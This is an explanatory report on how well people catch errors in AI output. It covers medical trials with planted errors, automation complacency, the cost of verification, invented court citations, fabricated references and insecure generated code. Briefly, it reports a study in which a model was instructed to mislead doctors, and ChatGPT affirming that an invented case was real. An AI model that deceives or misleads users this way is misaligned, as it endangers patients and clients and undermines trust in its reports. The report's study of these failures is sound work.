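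Checking prevents more harm when the most harmful errors are also the easiest to notice. *EduPanel* (2026) gives some evidence that people notice larger errors more often. Researchers planted errors of different sizes in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts review the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. But in other work, the size of an error is only loosely related to the harm it does. For example, a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is a small change to the text but could kill someone.

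The experts often recognised a problem without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's rating was a planted error, compared with 17% where it was correct. The d in the harm formula should therefore count only errors that somebody corrects.

### When errors are rare

The accountant's checks caught 80% of errors whatever the error rate, but in practice people are worse at finding things they seldom see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data for AI systems missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one condition, 10% of items were targets, and individuals missed more than half of them. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced the misses, but not in that condition, because a majority vote can't help when most of the voters are wrong.

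A fall in detection could cancel out part of a model's improvement, but only a steep fall would cancel all of it. Suppose the stakes are high enough that the accountant checks every letter from both models. At an error rate of 4%, if she catches 80% of errors, 0.8 errors per 100 letters get through. At an error rate of 1%, her detection rate would have to fall to 20% for the same number to get through. If it fell to 50%, 0.5 would get through, which is fewer than before but well above the 0.2 she might have expected from still catching 80%.

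Attention also drifts when a machine behaves consistently. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

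After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability. The decline therefore depended on having other tasks to do, which most people who use a language model at work also have.

There is some evidence against the idea that these participants were using their time sensibly when they watched a reliable system less. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a similar flight simulation. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, and people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties for how they monitored it. These results depend on the penalty that the modellers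 assigned to each lapse.

The amount of work people hand over also matters. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared more and less automated versions of the same tasks. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). It also went with poorer awareness of what was happening (−0.29).

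The trade-off was sharper in the experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlations there were +0.68 and −0.90, though they came from at most six experiments. By analogy, an accountant who asks a model to list the relevant tax rules may notice a mistake more easily than one who asks it what the client should do.

The analogy to language models is limited because most participants in these experiments were students, and the breakdowns were total and obvious, unlike a wrong sentence in a fluent letter. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. The effect plausibly runs in the same direction for language models, but these experiments don't justify using −0.34 in the harm formula.

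### Why checking can cost more than writing

The £10 cost of a check was also a convenient assumption. *The Checking Problem (2026)*, which is about AI in regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking an output relative to producing it matters most. Copying an invoice number from a document takes time, but comparing two numbers takes seconds, so a tool that extracts them pays for itself even if somebody reviews everything. But checking advice on whether a client should restructure a business can take nearly as long as working it out from scratch.

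In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association, Karen Feigh calls the time and mental energy that checking takes the "verification burden". Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems at Georgia Tech, argues that verification is a different task from writing, and no easier. People remember what they produced far better than what they only read, so a reviewer starts with a weaker grasp of the material than an author would have. The reviewer may also lack the expertise to have written it.

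Checking has no clear end either. A writer can usually tell when a letter is finished, but a reviewer doesn't know whether it contains an error. Finding nothing after ten minutes could mean that the letter is sound or that the reviewer hasn't looked in the right place. Lijo's model gives a stopping point, but only to someone who already knows the error rate and how quickly errors are found.

A reviewer who finds an error has to correct it and then check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix required. If the reviewer finds nothing, they have no visible progress to show for their time, which makes it tempting to check less next time.

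Review time limits how much time a model can save. Lijo calculated the limit from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. If somebody reviews every output at that pace, even an instant and perfect model can't make the work more than about 3.7 times faster. OpenAI's announcement said models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out review time.

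Whether the burden of checking cancels the time saved depends on the work. Feigh points to a trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed they had been faster. The trial measured the whole job, so it doesn't isolate the time spent checking. Lijo's reanalysis found that the trial's data were compatible with AI having sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. In METR's follow-up late that year, nine returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, although METR warned that the tasks and developers were not a fair sample. Feigh says the research doesn't establish a universal verification "tax".

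Workers' reports suggest that AI may shift their effort to other tasks rather than reduce it. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, written for the polling company Gallup, that people who use AI often now spend less of the working day searching and writing, but most of them say their job demands as much mental effort as before. Checking AI output could explain why the effort hasn't fallen, but so could other work that fills the time they saved.

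### More outputs to check

N is also rising. In August 2025, 10% of US employees used AI at work every day, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*. A year later, 16% used it daily and 53% used it at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%).

If each daily user produced as much as before, a rise from 10% to 16% would mean 60% more outputs from this group. The error rate would have to fall by more than a third to keep the number of errors the same. But these surveys count people rather than outputs, and people may now use AI for more or fewer tasks. AI use also still accounts for a small share of US work hours, an estimated 6.3% in May 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*).

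More use also brings more benefits, so a rise in total harm isn't by itself a reason to use models less. But reviewers' time doesn't grow as fast as use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites the payments company Stripe, whose AI system produces more than 1,300 proposed software changes a week. If a team can check only 100 of the 1,000 outputs its tools produce each week, and each check catches 80% of the errors in the output it covers, the team can't catch more than 8% of all errors. Adding outputs then lowers d, no matter how careful the reviewers are.

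*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the share of machine output people can verify will tend towards zero. A firm could have a second AI do the checking, which would make c very small. But if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes, the second will approve many of the first one's errors, and the firm will have records of them as checked output.

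## Do doctors catch wrong advice from a model?

Doctors who consult a language model miss many of its errors, even after training to evaluate its output. The evidence is stronger in medicine than in most professions because researchers have run randomised trials. These trials assign advice or tools to doctors at random, so differences in the doctors' results are probably due to what they were given.

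### A trial with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, which they report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

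Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the participating doctors earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, for listing findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps.

Doctors given unaltered model recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3%. The gap was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The two groups' top diagnoses scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

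These averages cover all six cases, although both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, the wrong recommendations lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. That figure is an inference rather than a trial result, and it may be too high, because a doctor who spotted one error might have distrusted good advice on the next case or had too little time left for it after checking the error.

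About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some doctors never looked at the recommendations. If those doctors lost nothing, a wrong recommendation lowered the scores of the doctors who used the model by about 40 points.

Every doctor in the trial had advice from a model, so the 28-point fall is the difference between scores with wrong advice and scores with right advice. Some doctors may have dropped a correct diagnosis of their own because of automation bias. Others may have had no idea what was wrong with the patient, and scored lower because they didn't get the help that right advice would have given them. Qazi and colleagues attribute the fall to automation bias, but the scores don't show how much of it came from each.

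### When access to a model helps

Other trials do include doctors without a model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 doctors in the United States in late 2023. All of them could use conventional resources such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. The six vignettes came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

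Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the doctors' scores. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

Some of the doctors may have seen better answers and rejected them, but many may never have seen the answer that scored 92%. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the doctors had no training and asked whatever they liked.

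Qazi's group found a much larger benefit in an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The 58 doctors in Pakistan who completed it had all taken AI training, so the trial can't show how much the training contributed to the benefit. Doctors with access to a model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points. Both groups took about the same time per case. The trial used a newer model than Goh and colleagues did (GPT-4o rather than GPT-4), and its unassisted doctors had far more room to improve.

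*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review (Sánchez, 2026), concludes that AI assistance has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but it counts only Goh and colleagues' trial as randomised evidence on that question. In a later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care, and doctors did modestly better with GPT-4.

### Should doctors defer more often?

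The model alone outscored the doctors who used it in Goh and colleagues' trial, and it did so by 11.5 points in the earlier Pakistani trial. On these vignettes, doctors would have done better by copying the model's answer every time than by exercising judgement. Medical Economics describes research in which having a person double-check the AI's work lowered performance when AI alone outperformed people. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

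This is the strongest medical case for less checking, but it depends on who prepares the information. Goh and colleagues warn that their result doesn't support diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in each vignette. A model that diagnoses well from a tidy summary might do worse if it had to interview the patient. Doctors in the Pakistani trial also outperformed the model in 31% of cases, despite its higher average. Qazi told his university, LUMS, that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors the model seemed to have missed.

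### Wrong advice during a consultation

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), doctors had to gather the facts themselves. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, a language model that answered questions but didn't volunteer a diagnosis. A second AI system listened and produced a running list of possible diagnoses, with questions the doctor could ask. The doctor could see its suggestions in 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120 it ran in the background, so the researchers could check how often doctors agreed with suggestions they hadn't seen.

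Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was right in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points after adjustment. The first diagnosis was right in 56% of consultations with the assistant and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. The paper's counts show what happened to the doctors' first diagnoses when it was right and when it was wrong:

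| | Assistant hidden | Assistant visible |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right, doctor right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Suggestion wrong, doctor right | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Suggestion wrong, doctor made the same mistake | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

The middle row is inferred by subtraction. With the assistant visible, for example, doctors got 79 first diagnoses right, and 73 of those matched a correct suggestion, leaving 6 that did not.

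Like the follow rate in the puzzle experiments, the 57% overstates how many people the wrong advice misled, because doctors who couldn't see the assistant made the same mistake 40% of the time. The adjusted difference of 17 points is the better estimate of overreliance, but it is uncertain (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), and Cusacovich and colleagues treat it as a possible sign.

More worryingly, the doctors seemed to move towards the assistant's suggestions by about the same amount whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Seeing a suggestion made them about 18 points more likely to agree with it when it was right, and about 17 points more likely when it was wrong. These figures come from small, unadjusted counts.

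The comparison probably makes the assistant look better than it is, because doctors who couldn't see it were not allowed to look anything up. The researchers also chose difficult cases on purpose, and their affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### How the error rate changes the net effect

A model can mislead doctors and still improve their results overall. Let G be the average gain when its advice is right, H the average loss when its advice is wrong, and p the share of its advice that is wrong. Then

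net effect = (1 − p) × G − p × H

and the model helps as long as p is below G ÷ (G + H).

In the Madrid simulation, correct suggestions raised the share of right first diagnoses by about 18 points, and wrong suggestions lowered it by about the same amount. The assistant would therefore improve first diagnoses overall if it were right more than half the time. With 38% of its suggestions wrong, these effects imply a net gain of about 4 points. The gain would be about 14 points if 10% were wrong, and there would be a loss of about 4 points if 60% were wrong.

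Doctors might trust a more accurate assistant more, so H could rise as p falls. If each wrong suggestion did twice as much harm, 36 points instead of 18, and 10% of suggestions were wrong, the net gain would still be about 13 points. However, the formula counts every diagnosis equally. A 13-point gain would not be worthwhile if the extra right answers were mostly on minor infections and the extra wrong ones were on blood clots in the lung.

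The trial with planted errors compared right advice with wrong advice, so its 28-point difference combines the gain from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. The earlier Pakistani trial suggests that the gain could account for a large part of that difference, because access to a model added 27.5 points there. If so, many of the doctors who received wrong advice did about as well as they would have without a model. This comparison is rough, since the trials had different participants and provided the model's help in different ways. A third group with no model would have allowed the gain and the harm to be measured separately.

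The value of p also depends on the question a doctor asks. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes how Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues took 21 models through 29 standard vignettes step by step. Medical Economics reports that the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given complete information. But more than 80% of the time they failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider before the answer is clear. An inadequate list can still contain the right condition, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, a doctor who learns to trust a model's final diagnoses may trust it too much at the start of a consultation.

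### Does experience protect doctors?

An older study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), suggests that experience helps doctors catch wrong advice, but not enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, without using a language model, and made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong.

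AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on correct advice would have missed the difference. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others but still got more than half the ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings. That fits the survey of knowledge workers, in which people confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking, but this study can't separate confidence from skill.

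Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, another study without a language model. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers working alone rated 63% of the scans on which the AI gave a false alarm as unremarkable, but only 23% when they saw the AI's result. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. With so few readers, the result may depend heavily on the particular individuals.

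Experience may help doctors most when they can see the evidence themselves, as with a scan, and when the model's error is accidental. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues instructed a model to mislead the 225 doctors who used it, and found no clear sign that clinical experience protected them.

Less able doctors also stand to gain more from good advice. In the Madrid simulation, the assistant appeared to raise the scores of the doctors who did worst without it by about 35 points, and it didn't appear to help those who did best. Some of that difference is probably an artefact, because the researchers ranked the doctors by their results in the same study. A doctor who was merely unlucky in the unassisted consultations would seem to improve with the assistant. But if the pattern is real, the doctors who benefit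 most from a model may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

### From written cases to clinics

Researchers cannot ethically plant errors in the care of real patients, so they use written cases. These trials can establish that trained doctors sometimes follow bad advice they were free to ignore, but not how often this happens in a clinic. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, half of the recommendations given to one group were wrong, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate.

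Planted errors also differ from the ones models make on their own. In the Madrid study, the errors were the assistant's own, and they tended to fall on cases that also misled doctors. Doctors made the same mistake 40% of the time even without seeing the assistant's advice. Such errors are hard to notice, but following them does less harm because the doctor would often have been wrong anyway. A planted error may be easier to catch but do more harm when missed, because it replaces advice that was probably right, sometimes on a case the doctor could have solved alone.

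Vignettes leave out much of what happens after a diagnosis. A blood test may contradict it, or the patient may return a week later no better. Doctors in a clinic also know that a mistake could hurt somebody, but they can be interrupted. Leaving out the safeguards makes wrong advice look more dangerous than it is in practice, while leaving out the interruptions makes it look less dangerous. No trial has measured which effect is larger. The scores also measure diagnostic reasoning, not whether patients recover.

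### A trial with real patients

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot in two hospitals in western China, with 2,069 participants (patients or people caring for them) and 111 specialists. About two thirds of the participants talked to the chatbot on a phone for three or four minutes before the appointment. The chatbot then wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot without help from staff and 4.4 minutes for patients who didn't use it.

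Shorter consultations could mean that doctors had stopped thinking for themselves, so Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on those who hadn't. It did little better than guessing. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many diagnoses, tests or treatments the doctors recorded. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's content.

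The classifier's result is good evidence that doctors didn't copy the report's text, but the trial made copying difficult. Doctors read the report on the patient's phone, an arrangement the researchers chose to prevent copying, and spent about 15 seconds on it. A doctor could have taken the diagnosis from the report and written it in their usual style, leaving the classifier little to detect. Doctors also left many notes blank. What they did write rarely disagreed with the report, conflicting with it in only 3% to 6% of all the cases the researchers compared. This agreement could mean that the doctors followed the chatbot or that both were right.

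The chatbot's influence on doctors would not have been a problem if its reports were good. In cases where the doctor agreed with the chatbot or had written nothing, experts who didn't know the source rated the chatbot's diagnoses 4.5 out of 5 on average and the doctors' 2.5. But the blank notes lowered the doctors' ratings, and the comparison left out the cases where the two disagreed, which would show whether doctors were right to overrule the chatbot.

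The researchers planted no errors and didn't measure whether doctors caught the chatbot's own mistakes, so the trial can't give a detection rate. It also can't show what doctors would do if the report were easy to copy, as a draft is when software writes a patient message or clinical note directly in the record.

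## What harm has unchecked output done in law, consulting, government, research and software?

Outside medicine, most of the evidence on unchecked output comes from mistakes that somebody happened to catch. The documented cases have mainly wasted the time and money of courts, journals and clients. Most involve a source that does not exist, which makes the mistake easy to prove but may make these cases unrepresentative.

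### Court filings with invented cases

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, one of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it produced several that did not exist. He asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. A colleague signed the brief without looking the cases up. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them, and when the court demanded copies, Mata's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also made up.

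In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The lawyer who did the research said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent cases. His only check was to ask ChatGPT itself, which was unlikely to reveal the mistake.

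Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

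The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

The fall is less certain than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so he has since added more than 200 older ones. If the third-quarter count grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 500, more than the current first-quarter count.

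Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks. In the entries for late April 2026, courts typically warned them, but some faced worse consequences. An Iowa appeals court treated one litigant's arguments as abandoned because she had no valid authority for them, though she may not have had a good argument to begin with. Lawyers more often had to pay, usually between $1,000 and $2,500, but $17,200 in one Alabama case.

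A senior crown prosecutor in Britain made the same mistake, citing an imaginary precedent to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search. The prosecutor may not have chosen to use a language model, since search engines now show such answers above the results.

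### When the judge misses it too

In a murder case in Georgia, invented citations ended up in the judge's ruling. Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life plus 13 years for murdering Kenneth Herring and for related crimes, asked for a new trial. According to Justice Land (2026) in *Payne v. State*, the prosecutor used AI to draft her briefs opposing the request, without verifying the citations, and to draft a proposed order for the judge to sign. In September 2025 the judge denied Payne a new trial in an order that the prosecutor had largely prepared. Nine of the order's citations either did not exist or did not support the point being made.

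The prosecutor, her office and the judge could each have caught the errors by looking up the cases. The opinion doesn't mention any earlier objection from Payne's lawyers. The justices of the Supreme Court of Georgia raised the problem at oral argument in March 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*.

The prosecutor first told the justices she didn't believe the citations had been in her draft. They pointed out that the same cases appeared in her briefs. She then admitted that she hadn't checked them, identified twelve more bad citations in her filings to the trial court, and withdrew nine from her brief to the Supreme Court.

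The court suspended her from practising before it for six months. It also threw out the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. The justices did not decide whether Payne deserved a new trial, so the harm to Payne and Herring's family was a longer wait for that decision. The court also complained about the time it had spent uncovering the misconduct.

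A judge who signs a lawyer's draft may assume that the lawyer has checked it and that the other side would have objected to anything false. Two of the justices similarly dissented from the decision to admonish the district attorney's office, reasoning that a district attorney has to be able to rely on her staff. That reliance made more sense when lawyers normally had to find a case before citing it, but a supervisor can no longer assume that anyone has seen the case.

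Other decision-makers have relied on invented authorities with no record that the citations came from a lawyer's draft. Charlotin lists a Québec arbitrator whose award cited four cases and a scholarly work that don't exist. A court annulled the award in April 2026. A company director's lawyers alleged that a tribunal in Mumbai had cited Indian Supreme Court judgments that they could not trace. The Supreme Court ordered a list of the disputed citations, but Charlotin's entry doesn't record a finding.

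Lawyers can also get invented cases from tools made for legal research. Many of these tools retrieve real documents and have a model write an answer from them, but they still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Charlotin's database lists LexisNexis products as the source in two cases from April 2026, in which judges fined the lawyers $2,500 each. Lawyers may well trust a legal publisher's tool more than a general chatbot, but the database can't show whether that is why these two didn't check.

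The cost of checking is a poor excuse for citing invented cases. Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour takes two minutes to look up a case, so each check costs $10. If every invented case led to a $2,500 fine, checking would pay for itself once more than one citation in 250 was invented. If courts noticed only a tenth of the invented cases, the threshold would still be only one in 25, even before counting the harm to her client and her reputation. Unlike the accountant who skipped checks because her clients bore most of the loss, a lawyer has good selfish reasons to check. Lawyers who don't check have probably misjudged how often the model invents cases, or assumed that somebody else had checked.

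### Reports for governments and clients

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid it for a report on an automated system of welfare penalties. The Associated Press reported in October that the published version contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment and references to academic work that did not exist. In a revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model from OpenAI.

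The report had been on the department's website since July. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem because the report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He recognised the error without having to look anything up. Deloitte's reviewers and the officials who accepted the report could have checked the references, but may not have known the field well enough to find the title odd.

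The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. If so, the invented sources did not affect the advice, and the main losses were money and confidence. But a government pays for an independent review partly to get evidence it can trace to its source. False references also leave readers unsure whether the rest of the report was checked.

A report on AI from KPMG, another large firm, contained AI hallucinations, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, June 2026).

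A search for sources would not have exposed how a police officer in England used Microsoft's Copilot in an assault case. The officer gave it a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a victim personal statement, in which victims tell the court how a crime has affected them. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, quotes the officer's request for a text that would bring the longest possible sentence and make "a judge or reader weep".

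The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence, but the judges said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The force took the officer off frontline duty. Even if every fact in the statement was true, it could have influenced a judge, because the court would assume the emotion in it was the witness's own.

### Invented references in research

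Scientists have made the same mistake with seemingly clerical work. *谁的锅？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal *PNAS* published in September 2025 and retracted in July 2026. The two authors said they had used Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify medical papers in a public index, into formatted references. They did not check the result, and most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. Ordinary reference software looks up each number, but a language model can generate a reference that merely looks right.

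The authors, peer reviewers and editors could all have searched for the titles. They may have skipped the reference list because formatting doesn't seem likely to introduce factual errors, which is the reason many workers gave for not checking trivial tasks.

Checking doesn't always catch errors either. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who studies AI in health care, had a chatbot polish a commentary, then checked every reference because he knew that models invent them. He still missed an invented reference the chatbot had added, and a journal editor queried it. Topaz described this in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, and said it prompted him to measure how often invented references get published.

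An audit by Topaz's team, published in *The Lancet*, covered 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. In the first seven weeks of 2026, the rate was one in 277, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Review articles, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines, had a rate 57% higher than that of other papers. When the team checked, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted, Topaz told 林.

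A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found far more. The researchers checked 111 million references in four archives for titles that match no known work. Some genuine references fail this test, for example because of typos, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before language models became common. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in the biology archive bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central (the archive Topaz's team used), 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which mainly holds social science and law. The researchers estimated that the four archives would take in about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

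The two audits of PubMed Central produced very different counts of invented references. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, about 27 times fewer.

Some of the gap comes from what each team counted. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz's audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and that it estimated how many of the flagged references were really false but not how many false ones it missed. Invented papers have no genuine identifier, so the audit may have excluded many of them. Zhao and colleagues may have overcounted, because their method treats any rise in untraceable titles since 2022 as hallucination, even if it occurred because authors cited more obscure material or databases were slow to list new papers.

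Faulty software can greatly inflate estimates of fabricated citations. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models were untraceable. He withdrew that result in November. İlter (2026) explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that his software had garbled references while reading them from PDF files. When he checked the papers' source files instead, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the citations he had originally counted as untraceable turned out to be fabricated.

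The 13 also show why automatic checks miss some inventions. Nine used parts of real publications, such as a real subject with invented authors. Two of these had the correct identifier for the paper they distorted, so anyone who clicked the link would have reached a real paper and might have stopped checking.

İlter also disagrees with Zhao and colleagues about who is responsible. Eleven of İlter's 13 cases were in two papers, which suggests a few careless authors, though 50 papers is a small sample. Zhao and colleagues found the increase spread thinly over many papers, with higher rates among small teams and authors who had published little.

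Still, counts that people confirmed by hand have also risen. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) verified 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. It is therefore much clearer that invented references are increasing than how common they are. Papers take months to appear, so if better models have reduced invented citations in court filings during 2026, journals might not show the same improvement until 2027.

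Editors and reviewers catch few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references with their published versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Peer reviewers mainly judge whether a study is sound, and they have little reason to suspect that a paper with a plausible title and a well-known author doesn't exist.

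### Code that works but isn't safe

Insecure code is harder to notice than an invented reference because it often does what the developer asked. Suppose a model writes a login page that inserts whatever a user types directly into a database command. An attacker can type a command of their own and read the whole database, but the page works for honest users and passes the developer's tests, so the developer will find the flaw only by looking for it.

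In 2025 the security company Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks and found security flaws in 45% of the results. This figure doesn't measure the rate in ordinary software, because Veracode picked tasks in which known weaknesses could occur and scored the code without anyone reviewing it first. Developers now also use newer models.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), an older experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford, is a better test of what people accept. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer flaws. The assistant was an early one and many participants were students, so the size of the effect may be different for newer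 assistants and professional programmers. The participants' false confidence resembles that of the people who consulted a faulty chatbot about puzzles.

Developers say they review generated code. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. Most said they would not be comfortable using generated code in a live product without human review, and some others would use it unreviewed only for non-critical tasks.

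However, about half of respondents said they often or very often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues, and a clear majority said they frequently relied on one instead of coworkers or meetings. Senior developers turned to a model first less often than others. 45 people expected to work more slowly without these tools, while 35 expected little or no difference.

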